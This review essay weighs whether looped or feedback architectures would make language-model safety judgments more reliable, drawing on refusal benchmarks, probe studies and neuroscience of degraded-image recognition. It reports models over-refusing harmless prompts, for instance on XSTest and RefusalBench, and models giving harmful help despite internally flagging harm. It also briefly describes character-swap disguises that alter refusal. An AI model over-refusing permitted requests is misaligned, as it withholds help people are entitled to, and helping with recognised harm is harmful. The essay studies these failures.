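# Recurrence and top-down feedback in model depth: do they make safety judgments more reliable?

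## Safety judgments, network depth and three ways of going back

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Most are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers once, from first to last. Some newer designs go back by running the same layers again, adjusting the number of repeats during processing, or feeding the output of later layers to earlier ones. Developers train models to refuse some requests and answer others, so every prompt calls for a safety judgment. It is an open question whether going back improves that judgment. The answer depends largely on what a single pass can already do and what counts as an improvement.

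### How text becomes hidden states

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Each layer then updates these hidden states in two steps. Attention mixes in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and a feedforward network then transforms the result for each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

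Here h(t, l) is the hidden state of token t after layer l. A model that generates text from left to right computes h(t, l) from h(1, l−1), h(2, l−1) and so on up to h(t, l−1), and from nothing else. So a token never receives information from later tokens, and layer 5 never receives information from layer 20. For the same token, this is because layer 20 runs after layer 5. For an earlier token, layer 20 may have already finished, but no connection carries its output back to layer 5.

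In the question "How do I kill a Python process?", the model computes the hidden state of "kill" with only "How do I" as context. At "Python", the sentence could still be about a snake. Attention can first combine the three words at "process" and identify the harmless sense, stopping a running program. The hidden state of "kill" doesn't contain that sense at any layer. The model has to compute it by the last layer at "process", the question mark, or the formatting tokens after the user's text.

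An ordinary stack of layers can tell safe prompts from unsafe ones that resemble them. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe contrasts, pairing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". With its original system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's text), Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that instruction, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. The layers were the same, so a shortage of depth cannot explain the difference. GPT-4 refused none of the 25 safe prompts built on words with two meanings. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) measured a false-refusal rate of 4.4% on the XSTest prompts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model with 32 layers. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour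 in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) screened six production models and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated.

If going back helps, it should help on harder cases than this one. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) give an idea of what a harder case looks like in *Racing Thoughts*. They told Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, that the speaker was holding a fishing rod and saw a bank. They then asked either whether the bank was a geographical feature or whether it was a financial institution. With no other text in the prompt, the model performed at ceiling. With up to five unrelated sentences added, its accuracy dropped sharply. They propose that the question's tokens read from the word "bank" mainly in the middle layers, and that the unrelated text makes "bank" settle into one sense at a later layer. If it settles too late, the question's tokens have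 already read from "bank" before its sense was clear.

They tested this by copying the hidden state of "bank" from a later layer into an earlier one and letting the model continue from there. Accuracy rose, and it rose by a similar amount when they held the copied state fixed through the layers in between, so the gain seems to come from having the information early enough rather than from extra processing. This is probably the most direct evidence that an ordinary transformer loses something because its later layers can't send information back to earlier ones. The test was lenient, however, because they tried many combinations of layers for each pair of questions and counted a success if any one of them worked. Random noise tested the same way helped only slightly. None of the questions concerned harm, and Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) note in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*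 that newer and stronger models make the "bank" mistake much less often, although they still regard it as a limitation of the architecture.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

In a safety judgment, a model first represents a request as harmful or not, and then refuses, partially refuses, or helps. Röttger and colleagues counted partial refusals separately because they are common and odd. For example, a model may object that killing time is unsafe and then list ways to pass the time at an airport.

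A network can represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether it will refuse the request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last formatting token after it. The states grouped by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and by whether the model was going to refuse at the second. The difference between the groups' averages gives a direction in hidden-state space, and researchers can push a hidden state along that direction to see what changes. Zhao and colleagues took a harmless request and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same push makes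 the model refuse ordinary requests.

So a model can register a request as harmless and still refuse it, or register it as harmful and still help. Li and Harris measured the second failure in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and versions of it that skip layers to save computation. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, at each layer. By layer 16 the probe reached an AUROC of 0.946, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time. Yet of 200 harmful prompts, 62 produced a positive danger signal at layer 20 and still ended in a harmful answer. Skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into harmful help for six combinations of prompt and layer, but left 170 other refusals unchanged.

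If a model refuses more harmful requests after extra passes, the passes may have improved its recognition of harm or strengthened the step from recognition to refusal, and we cannot tell which from the refusal rate alone. The answer may also vary between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal depended specifically on harm in two of them and on broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear. The models also differed in how they committed to a refusal. Developers can work on the connection between recognition and refusal directly, without changing the number of layers. *HARC* (2026) is a training method that makes the two directions move together.

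More computation does not always help either. Li and Harris took a layer-skipping model that gave harmful answers to 50% of a set of harmful prompts and restored one skipped layer at a time while the model read the prompt. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 cut the rate to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 cut it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 did not change it. Skipping layers is not the same as repeating them, but the result is a reason not to assume that more depth means more safety.

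### What counts as more reliable

At minimum, a model should refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. The refusal gap measures this by taking the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses and subtracting the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 15 of 100 harmless ones, its gap is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. A model that refuses every prompt has a gap of 0, as does a model that refuses none.

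Testing only harmful prompts can hide a model's complete failure to distinguish them from harmless ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on matched prompts and found refusal rates of 0.92 on the harmful ones and 0.10 on the harmless ones, a gap of 0.82. When they disguised both sets by swapping characters, the model refused 0.99 of each, and the gap fell to exactly 0. Under the same disguise, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept a gap of 0.61 but refused slightly fewer harmful prompts than Llama, so a test of harmful prompts alone would have ranked it as less safe.

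Over-refusal still needs its own figure, because different mixtures of errors can give the same gap. A model that refuses 75% of harmful prompts and no harmless ones also has a gap of 0.75. The difference is large in actual use, where most requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 prompts are harmful. The model that refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 15% of harmless ones would refuse 90 harmful prompts and 14,985 harmless ones. Laboratories do report both kinds of result. Anthropic, for instance, reports that Claude Opus 5 has a high rate of harmless responses to harmful single-turn requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

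A reliable judgment should also stay the same when only the wording changes, but models' judgments often shift. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026), appending one alarming word, unrelated to the request, to prompts that eight models had otherwise answered raised refusal by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a single word with a synonym in harmless prompts that the models had refused lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points. Consistency alone is not enough, though. On the biology research prompts of *RefusalBench* (2026), Amazon Nova Pro refused between 0% and 86.7% depending on how the prompt was framed, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94.4% and 100%. But Opus 4.7 also refused 83.3% to 100% of the prompts in the benign tier.

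Looped models, which run the same layers several times, raise another question of consistency that ordinary models do not, because the same weights can run with four loops or sixteen. If the verdict on a request changes with the loop count, an operator who lowers the count to save money also changes the safety behaviour, perhaps without noticing.

Finally, there is resistance to attacks, which disguise or reframe a request to get a harmful answer. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. It depends on who or what labels the answers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues stopped reporting it after the automatic judge they had used flagged 61% to 70% of responses to plain harmless prompts as successful attacks.

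### Three designs

The simplest way of going back is to repeat layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a 3.5-billion-parameter model with two opening layers, a block of four layers that repeats, and two closing layers. With 32 loops the eight actual layers amount to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation. Each loop starts from the hidden states that the previous loop produced and also receives the output of the opening layers again, so the original input stays available throughout. In the running example, the first loop might end with the computing sense in place at "process". The second loop then begins from there, and its first layer can read "kill" again in that light. The word "kill" itself still receives nothing from the words after it, however many loops the model runs. (The equations belong with the looped models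 themselves, as do the first safety measurements.)

A looped model can also vary the number of repeats. After each loop, an exit rule determines whether to stop, either for the whole input or token by token. The rule might be a small trained component, or a simple check that another loop has hardly changed the predicted next token. Stopping early uses less computation on easy text. But a prediction can look stable before the model has resolved whether a request is harmful, and an exit rule trained for speed isn't specifically trained to keep looping until then.

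Feedback links are more selective than loops. A looped model sends its hidden states back to the start of the block and runs the whole block again, while a feedback link carries information from a chosen later layer to a chosen earlier one. For example, it could make the resolved meaning of "process" at layer 20 available to layer 5 of the tokens that follow. Lepori and colleagues did something similar by hand when they copied the state of "bank" from a later layer to an earlier one, but a trained link would have to work without anyone picking the right word and layers. Feedback links are also the design closest to the brain's top-down connections, through which higher areas influence lower ones.

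### Recurrence in depth, across tokens, and in writing

Engineers use "recurrence" for several different things. A looped transformer is recurrent in depth, meaning that it processes the same tokens again before it produces any output. A classical recurrent network is recurrent across tokens, carrying a hidden state forward from each word to the next. Mozer and colleagues stress that the two have different capabilities. Looping does not let a model keep updating its representation of events indefinitely, because each update that builds on the last must still happen at a greater depth, and the number of loops is limited. Linking a late layer at one token to an early layer at the next removes that limit, but it makes training much slower because the tokens of a text can no longer all be processed in parallel.

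Ordinary transformers can already send information from late layers back to early ones through written chain of thought. The model writes out intermediate reasoning, and each token it writes re-enters at the first layer, so the early layers can use earlier conclusions when processing everything that follows. A written token carries much less information than the hidden state. In the model of Geiping and colleagues, a token carries at most 16 bits because the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, while the hidden state holds 5,280 numbers. Some models avoid this limit with latent steps, which use the hidden state itself as the next input instead of a token. This combines recurrence in depth with recurrence across tokens.

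People can read written reasoning, though it does not always reflect what the network computed. It also makes it harder to compare models with and without recurrence in depth. A model that writes "the user wants to stop a program" before it answers has already passed the harmless sense back to its early layers, without loops or feedback links. A fair test of recurrence in depth therefore has to give both models the same limit on written reasoning, or allow neither to use it.

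## Feedback in the brain's recognition of degraded images

Neuroscientists have been testing whether recurrence and feedback are useful for much longer than AI researchers have. Many of their experiments use pictures of objects that are partly hidden, faint or broken into fragments, because experimenters can make such pictures harder in measured steps. Lateral connections and top-down feedback seem to help people and monkeys recognise hard pictures, and seem to matter less for easy ones. The strength of the evidence depends on whether an experiment only measures when information appears in the brain or interferes with the processing.

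### The ventral visual stream

Humans and monkeys recognise objects mainly with the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas that runs from V1, at the back of the head, through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). Each V1 neuron responds to a simple feature, such as an edge, in one small part of the view, while each IT neuron responds to more complex features over a much larger part. The joint activity of many IT neurons indicates which object is present.

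The first pass of signals along this chain is called the feedforward sweep. Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly (2014), in their review *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, put the first IT responses at about 80 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appears and the end of categorisation at about 150 milliseconds. This speed led many researchers to regard recognition as almost purely feedforward.

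Feedback connections are nearly as dense as feedforward ones throughout the visual stream. An area can influence the one below it within about 10 milliseconds of the first feedforward response, and feedback reaches V1 at around 100 milliseconds, before categorisation is complete. Attention signals from frontal and parietal cortex are slower, reaching the early visual areas after 150 to 170 milliseconds at the earliest, and mostly between 200 and 300.

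Wyatte and colleagues give the example of a bicycle with only its wheels visible. The wheels activate some of the IT neurons that respond to bicycles. These neurons send signals back to earlier areas, activating neurons there that respond to a frame and handlebars, which the picture doesn't show. This activity flows forward again, and IT ends up with nearly the response it would give to a whole bicycle. Lateral connections could produce a similar result within IT alone if the active bicycle neurons directly activated the others, and the two routes would look the same in many measurements.

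Researchers often use "local recurrence" for any recurrence within the ventral stream, so the term can mean lateral connections, feedback between neighbouring areas, or both. Evidence for local recurrence is therefore not always evidence against top-down feedback.

### Object information that arrives late

If hard pictures need more than one sweep, information about the object should appear in the brain later than it does for easy pictures. Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, looked for this delay with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They showed 15 people pictures of objects for 34 milliseconds each. For each millisecond of the MEG recording, they trained a classifier to tell which of two objects a person was viewing.

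For whole objects, the classifier's accuracy rose above chance at 79 milliseconds and peaked at 139. With 60% of the object covered, it rose above chance only at 123 milliseconds and peaked at 199. With 80% covered, it did not rise above chance, although people still categorised the objects better than chance. MEG therefore evidently misses some of the information the brain uses.

A weaker signal could look like a later one, because it takes longer to stand out from noise. Rajaei and colleagues checked for this by training the classifier on whole objects and testing it on covered ones, and vice versa. A difference in strength should have made one direction work better than the other. Instead, the matching patterns were shifted in time, which fits a real delay.

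Kar et al. (2019) located the delay more precisely by recording from 424 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw a picture for 100 milliseconds and then chose which of two objects it had contained. The researchers picked two sets of images from 1,320 pictures. The monkeys recognised the 266 "challenge" images far better than AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward image network, and both recognised the 149 "control" images about equally well.

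For each image, they found when a classifier reading the IT activity became as accurate as the monkeys. The median was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images. The median difference in when the neurons began to respond was only 0.17 milliseconds, and the timing in V4 didn't differ either. So the extra 30 milliseconds went into working out what the challenge images showed after the signals had reached IT. The delay also appeared when the monkeys looked at the images without a task, so the extra processing doesn't depend much on effort or intention.

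The researchers inspected the challenge images by eye and saw no single property that set them apart. Only some of the objects were partly covered, for example. "Hard" in this experiment means hard for a feedforward network, which is not quite the same as degraded.

These delays show that processing continues for longer, but they are correlational and do not show which connections are responsible. Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* that delays strongly suggest processing extended over time but do not prove recurrence. The order in which areas respond is somewhat more specific evidence. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, a review of how the brain completes hidden shapes, describes recordings in which V2 neurons responded to occluded objects 30 milliseconds before V1 neurons did. A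 feedforward signal would reach V1 first, so this order points to feedback from V2.

### Interrupting recognition with a mask

Backward masking is the most common way to interfere with recurrence in people. An experimenter briefly shows a picture and then a second image, such as high-contrast noise, in the same place. On the usual account, the feedforward sweep from the picture stays ahead of the mask all the way up the visual stream, but by the time higher areas send signals back, the lower areas are already processing the mask. The returning signals no longer match the activity there, which disrupts the exchange between the areas.

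If this account is right, a mask should most impair recognition of pictures that a single sweep cannot resolve. In an earlier experiment that their review describes, Wyatte and colleagues covered parts of objects or lowered their contrast, and started the mask 100 milliseconds after the picture. The mask had little effect on recognition of relatively clear pictures and a much larger effect on recognition of heavily degraded ones.

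In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2018) asked 21 people to sort pictures of whole objects or scattered fragments of them into five categories, so guessing would give 20% correct. Without a mask, people scored about 80% when 35% of the object was visible and 59% when only 10% was. A mask that began within 100 milliseconds severely reduced scores on the fragments, but it reduced scores on whole objects only at the shortest intervals. The researchers found similar effects with unfamiliar shapes, so the result doesn't depend on having seen the same kinds of object partly hidden before.

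An earlier experiment had recorded from electrodes in the visual cortex of epilepsy patients while they viewed fragmented objects. Tang and colleagues also showed the same pictures, with masks, to 33 other people. Masking tended to impair recognition more for pictures that had produced later responses in the patients. The correlation was 0.37, which accounts for only about 14% of the variation (0.37² ≈ 0.14). But each delay came from a single trial in someone other than the people tested with masks, and this much noise would lower the measured correlation even if the true relationship were strong.

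Rajaei and colleagues used MEG to record brain activity during masking. When objects were 60% covered, the mask removed the late peak in object information at around 200 milliseconds. It had no significant effect on the MEG results or people's accuracy when the objects were whole.

A competing explanation is that the mask also weakens the feedforward signal. Neurons in V1 keep responding to a picture for some time, and a mask may cut that response short, so later areas receive less information. Losing part of the signal can leave a clear picture recognisable but not a degraded one, so the mask would do more harm to degraded pictures even without feedback. People also recognise whole objects with close to 100% accuracy, so a mask could destroy some information without changing their answers. *Feedforward and feedback processes in vision* (Kafaligonul, Breitmeyer and Öğmen, 2015) summarises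 a computer model of V1 and V2 in which feedforward and feedback processes both predict several features of masking.

The unchanged MEG signals for whole objects count against the rival explanation, since a general loss of feedforward signal should have reduced them too. But this result may not hold for all ordinary pictures. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) showed people 24 photographs of everyday objects on natural backgrounds, none of them deliberately degraded. A mask appeared after either 17 or 600 milliseconds. Among the 31 people recorded with scalp electrodes (EEG), accuracy was about 79% with the early mask and 87.5% with the late one. Brain activity patterns for the same photograph also differed between the two conditions from about 120 milliseconds.

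Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to recurrence, which they define broadly to include lateral connections and every kind of feedback. The rival explanation could also account for at least some of the difference. Under either explanation, it would be too strong to conclude that interrupting the later processing doesn't impair recognition of easy pictures. Masking is a causal test in that the experimenter decides when to interrupt processing, but a mask doesn't target feedback connections alone.

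### Silencing and stimulating the brain

Transcranial magnetic stimulation allows a more direct test, because a magnetic pulse briefly disrupts a chosen brain area. In one experiment reviewed by Wyatte and colleagues, pulses over V1 and V2 between 90 and 210 milliseconds after a picture appeared made people worse at judging whether it contained an animal. In another, pulses over V1 impaired performance during two separate periods, at about 100 and 220 milliseconds. IT has already begun to respond by the second period, so V1 appears to contribute again after passing on its first signals. The later pulse might instead disrupt delayed feedforward signals, because low-contrast parts of a picture produce slower responses. Wyatte and colleagues consider this unlikely to matter for fairly unambiguous pictures, but they can't exclude it.

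A cooling experiment on monkeys provides stronger evidence for top-down feedback. Researchers used cooling to temporarily inactivate V5, a motion area that sends feedback to V1, V2 and V3. Neurons in those lower areas then responded much more weakly to moving bars, and the loss was greatest when the bars were hard to see. This shows that a higher area has a causal effect on lower ones, but the result concerns neurons' responses to bars, not the animal's ability to recognise an object.

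Kar and DiCarlo (2021) report the most relevant test for object recognition in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*. They used a drug to inactivate parts of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex in monkeys while recording from IT. This area lies at the front of the brain, outside the ventral stream, and exchanges signals with IT. During inactivation, the later part of the IT response carried poorer information about the object, and the monkeys did worse on the images that IT normally takes longer to resolve. This is causal evidence that a higher area supports recognition of hard images in particular. Because the drug stops everything the prefrontal neurons do, the experiment can't show what signals they send or by which route.

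The best causal evidence on lateral connections comes from experiments in mice on illusory contours, the edges that people see between suitably placed shapes where none are drawn. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025) identified neurons in V1 that respond to such contours and used light to activate only those neurons. The upper layers of V1 then completed the activity pattern that normally accompanies an illusory contour, even though no picture was on display. The layer of V1 that receives input from the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex, did not represent the contour.

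Earlier work had attributed illusory contours in V1 mainly to feedback from higher areas, so this result gives lateral connections a larger role. But it shows only that these neurons can start the completion, not that a mouse needs them to see the contour. Higher areas probably contribute too. When the researchers activated V1 neurons that respond to real line segments, the contour pattern appeared in higher visual areas but not in V1.

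There is causal evidence for top-down feedback in monkeys recognising objects and for lateral recurrence in mice processing contours. For people recognising partly hidden objects, the evidence does not distinguish between the two. Rajaei and colleagues argue that the connections involved are mostly local, because the object information stayed near the same sensors from 110 to 200 milliseconds and feedback from prefrontal cortex usually becomes prominent only after 200 milliseconds. They do not rule out long-range feedback, especially for objects on natural backgrounds, and Kar and DiCarlo's result is a reason to keep considering it. Tang and colleagues leave open whether the delays come from lateral connections, top-down signals or both.

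### What people already know

In all these experiments, the hard pictures differ physically from the easy ones. Two-tone images, also called Mooney images after the psychologist Craig Mooney, avoid this problem. An experimenter makes one by converting a photograph to black and white with no greys. Many look like meaningless blotches at first, but after seeing the original photograph, a viewer usually recognises the object at once. The image has not changed, so the difference must come from what the viewer now knows.

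This is good evidence that knowledge affects perception, but it doesn't show that the knowledge travels through top-down feedback each time. Seeing the photograph might have altered the feedforward connections, or a later stage might interpret the same visual signal differently. The timing of brain responses helps a little. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion* describes an experiment in which learning names for ambiguous, partly hidden shapes changed a later component of people's EEG response. In a follow-up experiment, the two earliest components depended only on the structure of the shapes, while a later one depended on both structure and knowledge. This is consistent with knowledge affecting later processing but not the first sweep.

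Knowing what hides an object can also help people recognise it. Tang and colleagues found that people recognised objects better behind a visible black surface than when the same kind of parts were missing. Kang and colleagues call the likely mechanism "explaining away". Once viewers identify the covering object, they can attribute the missing features to it rather than to a strange shape in the object behind it. Kang and colleagues report evidence consistent with this from an experiment on people.

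In *The neural processes of illusory occlusion in object recognition*, Ramírez-Haro, Moerel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the covering object still helps recognition when the brain has to construct it. They placed partial objects beside discs with a wedge cut out. When the wedges lined up, people saw an illusory triangle or square that seemed to hide the rest of the object. Rotating the discs removed the illusion. The researchers asked 138 people whether the object was biological and 61 others whether it matched a word, and found no clear effect of the illusion on accuracy or speed.

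The evidence for no effect is weak. The Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no difference" by only about two to one in the word task and a little under three to one in the biological task. In EEG recordings from 29 people, information about the object appeared from about 100 milliseconds and information about the illusory covering shape from about 150, so the shape may have come too late to help. Lepori and colleagues propose a similar problem in a language model that settles the meaning of "bank" only after its processing of other words has already drawn on that word. The researchers who ran the illusion study also suggest that the objects may have been recognisable enough to need no filling in.

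### When going back misleads

The processes that restore missing parts of an image can also add parts that don't exist. For example, Wyatte and colleagues cite recordings in which V1 neurons responded to the missing edges of an illusory square from about 100 milliseconds, shortly after they would have responded to real edges. The same could happen in their bicycle example if the two visible wheels belonged to a pram. Feedback would then fill in handlebars and a saddle, and the extra processing would strengthen a wrong first guess.

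Strong expectations can override good evidence. Most people who look into the hollow side of a face mask see a normal face bulging towards them. A lifetime of seeing faces that bulge outward seems to outweigh shading and other depth cues. A common explanation is that knowledge of faces influences perception from the top down, although the illusion alone doesn't show which connections carry that influence.

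A judgment can also depend on what came just before. In perceptual hysteresis, a viewer watching a picture change gradually from one object into another keeps seeing the first object well past the midpoint. The viewer therefore interprets the same intermediate picture differently depending on the direction of the change. Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021) note in *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis* that earlier experiments found hysteresis in both vision and hearing, and that recurrent connections seem to be involved. This is plausible because a system that carries its previous state forward will tend to stay in it. That makes perception steadier when the input is noisy, but slower to react to a real change.

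### What this predicts for an artificial network

If the comparison with the brain holds, recurrence or feedback should improve an artificial network's judgments on hard inputs and do little for easy ones. The benefit should be greatest when the first pass extracts some of the relevant information but not enough to determine the answer. It should shrink when the input contains too little information for more processing to help. Cutting the extra passes short should harm judgments on hard inputs first, as a mask does. Xie and colleagues' results give reason to expect a small effect on easy inputs rather than none.

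Overall accuracy could hide such a benefit. Suppose that 5% of inputs are hard, and that extra passes raise accuracy on them from 60% to 80% while accuracy on the rest stays at 98%. Overall accuracy rises only from 96.1% to 97.1%, even though errors on the hard inputs fall by half. A test therefore needs separate accuracy figures for hard and easy inputs.

It also has to define "hard" in advance. Following Kar and colleagues' choice of images, it could use inputs that a comparable feedforward network gets wrong, since these need not look difficult to a person. But some of those errors will be due to chance, and almost any other network would do better on those inputs. To avoid counting this as a benefit of recurrence, researchers would need to identify the kinds of input on which the feedforward network fails and then compare both networks on new examples of those kinds.

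Finally, given the illusions and hysteresis, extra passes should sometimes turn a correct first answer into a wrong one, mostly when an unusual input resembles something familiar. Counting only the mistakes they correct would therefore overstate the value of the extra passes.

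## Recurrent and feedback networks for vision

Researchers can remove one kind of connection from an artificial vision network and leave everything else in place, which is very hard to do in a brain. Several groups have used such networks to test whether lateral and top-down connections help them recognise partly hidden or noisy objects. Networks with these connections have usually made fewer errors than the feedforward networks in the same experiments. But they also do more computation on each picture, and the few comparisons that account for this show a smaller advantage or none.

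### Filling in hidden parts

*Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* (O'Reilly, Wyatte and colleagues, 2013) modelled the ventral visual stream with one layer for V1, one for V2 and V4 together, and one for IT. Layers sent signals up and down, and inhibition within each layer suppressed all but the most active units. The model learned to sort pictures of objects into 100 categories. The researchers hid parts of an object by covering them with soft-edged discs in the same grey as the background.

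They compared the full model with a version that had no top-down signals but kept the inhibition. They also trained two feedforward networks with the same layers by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors. One had settings that kept most of its units inactive, much as inhibition did in the full model. The controls did not match the full model's computation, because the full model updated its units over many cycles for each picture.

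When half of an object was covered, the full model's IT layer still settled into the pattern it produced for the uncovered object. The right answer came about 15 cycles after IT first responded, compared with about 10 for a clear picture. Without top-down signals, the model filled in less of the missing activity but was just as accurate. Both versions beat the feedforward networks on heavily covered objects. At worst, the quieter feedforward network reached 66% of the full model's accuracy on familiar objects, and the other reached 31%. On unfamiliar, uncovered objects, the quieter feedforward network was more accurate than the full model (90.7% against 86.5%).

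O'Reilly and colleagues credit the inhibition, which eases when the input is weak and so lets faint signals through. They argue that top-down signals didn't raise accuracy because those signals start from the network's own first guess and strengthen it whether it is right or wrong. This reasoning applies when the higher layers have no other source of information, such as earlier context. A language model often has such context, for example an earlier message that makes the purpose of a request clear, so the negative result may not apply to it.

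### Comparing lateral and top-down connections

Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated the two kinds of connection. Their networks had two hidden layers and identified digits under "debris", fragments of other digits scattered over the picture. The input to layer m at time step t was

z(m, t) = B·h(m−1, t) + L·h(m, t−1) + T·h(m+1, t−1) + b

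Here h is the activity of a layer, b is a constant, and B, L and T are the weights of the bottom-up, lateral and top-down connections. The feedforward network, also called B, has only the bottom-up term and the constant. BL adds the lateral term, BT adds the top-down term, and BLT adds both. The top-down connection runs from the second hidden layer to the first.

The extra connections add weights, so the researchers also built two larger feedforward networks. B-F has twice as many features per layer, and each unit in B-K takes input from a larger patch of the layer below. The table gives the share of digits that each network got wrong.

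| Network | Weights | 10 fragments | 30 fragments | 50 fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9,898 | 6.24% | 40.73% | 75.63% |
| B-F | 38,218 | 4.23% | 31.16% | 68.49% |
| B-K | 26,794 | 1.73% | 11.68% | 29.58% |
| BT | 19,114 | 1.30% | 7.31% | 17.01% |
| BL | 28,330 | 0.77% | 3.72% | 11.13% |
| BLT | 37,546 | 0.80% | 3.70% | 9.32% |

BT made fewer errors than B-K with fewer weights, so the number of weights can't explain the whole advantage. The gap between BLT and B-K grew from about 1 percentage point under light debris to 20 under heavy debris, as expected from the comparison with the brain. Adding top-down connections to lateral ones made no measurable difference until the debris was heavy.

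The ranking was different on other tasks. B-K beat BT when the network had to name all of four or five overlapping digits. Recurrence gave a special benefit against random noise, contrary to what Spoerer and colleagues had expected. At the highest noise level, B-K got 17.4% of handwritten digits wrong, BL 11.5% and BT 8.7%. Part of the benefit may come from recurrence letting each unit gather information from further away. B-K's larger patches would give it some of the same benefit, which could explain why it was the best of the feedforward networks.

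The recurrent networks ran for four time steps and the feedforward networks for one, so none of the controls performed a comparable number of sequential processing steps.

### Is it feedback or depth?

Ernst and colleagues added a deeper control, B-D, which has four hidden layers instead of two and the same number of weights as BL. They tested it on pictures in which other objects covered 20% to 80% of the target. When handwritten digits could appear anywhere in the picture, B-D got 33.8% wrong, compared with 31.5% for BT, 25.2% for BL and 24.5% for BLT. B-D made slightly fewer errors than BLT when the target was always in the centre (16.0% against 17.3%) and on the most realistic set, 79 household objects (19.9% against 21.2%). Errors on the household objects rose with occlusion, and the ranking of the networks stayed similar.

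Ernst and colleagues suspect that B-D relied on the same parts of the target usually staying visible in the centred pictures. That is plausible, but B-D was also shallower than the recurrent networks. Over four time steps, the longest path through BT or BLT crosses eight hidden layers, because a signal can go up, come back down and go up again at each step. The longest path through BL crosses five. Adding top-down connections to BL therefore adds depth as well as feedback, and either could explain BLT's advantage over BL under heavy debris.

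This is an instance of a general objection that *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) states and then answers. An engineer can "unroll" any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps by making one copy of its layers for each step and connecting the copies in order. A top-down connection from layer 2 to layer 1 becomes a forward connection from layer 2 of one copy to layer 1 of the next. The unrolled network is a deeper feedforward network that gives exactly the same outputs. A gain that seems to come from feedback may therefore come from depth, or from reusing a small set of weights.

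Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte also describe evidence from residual networks (ResNets), deep feedforward image networks with connections that skip layers. Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio showed that a ResNet is equivalent to a recurrent network if certain layers have identical weights. ResNets with this restriction performed about as well as ordinary ones. Repeating layers can thus save many weights with little loss of accuracy, but the experiment gives no reason to expect repeated layers to perform better than separate ones.

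Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept that a recurrent network is equivalent to its unrolled feedforward version, but argue that recurrence is still useful. The unrolled network may be too large for a brain or a phone, while the recurrent one stores its weights once and reuses them. Fewer weights may also be easier to learn from limited data, although very large feedforward networks often generalise surprisingly well. A recurrent network can also run longer on hard pictures than on easy ones, whereas a feedforward network has a fixed depth.

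A later experiment by Spoerer and others, which the review describes, tested this last advantage. Their recurrent network stopped as soon as it was confident enough. By changing the confidence threshold, they made it match the accuracy of three feedforward networks of different sizes at about the same average computation. One network could therefore replace three, but it wasn't more accurate for the computation it used. Overall, the older evidence suggests that recurrence reduces the number of weights a network needs and makes run time flexible, but its advantage in accuracy is much less certain once computation is equal.

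In the networks of Ernst and colleagues, later steps reinforced a correct first guess in roughly 80% of test pictures and revised the guess in about 20%. Over these steps, the activity for a covered digit moved closer to the activity for an uncovered digit of the same kind. But the networks also developed hysteresis, as people do. When one digit gradually changed into another over 40 frames, the point where the network switched its answer depended on the direction of the change, with an average gap of about 6 frames for BLT and 9 for BL and BT. The researchers had trained the networks only to classify digits, so the hysteresis was a by-product.

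### Predictive feedback, step by step

Predictive coding is a theory of what the brain's top-down signals do. A higher layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the network repeatedly adjusts the higher layer to reduce the error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual activity.

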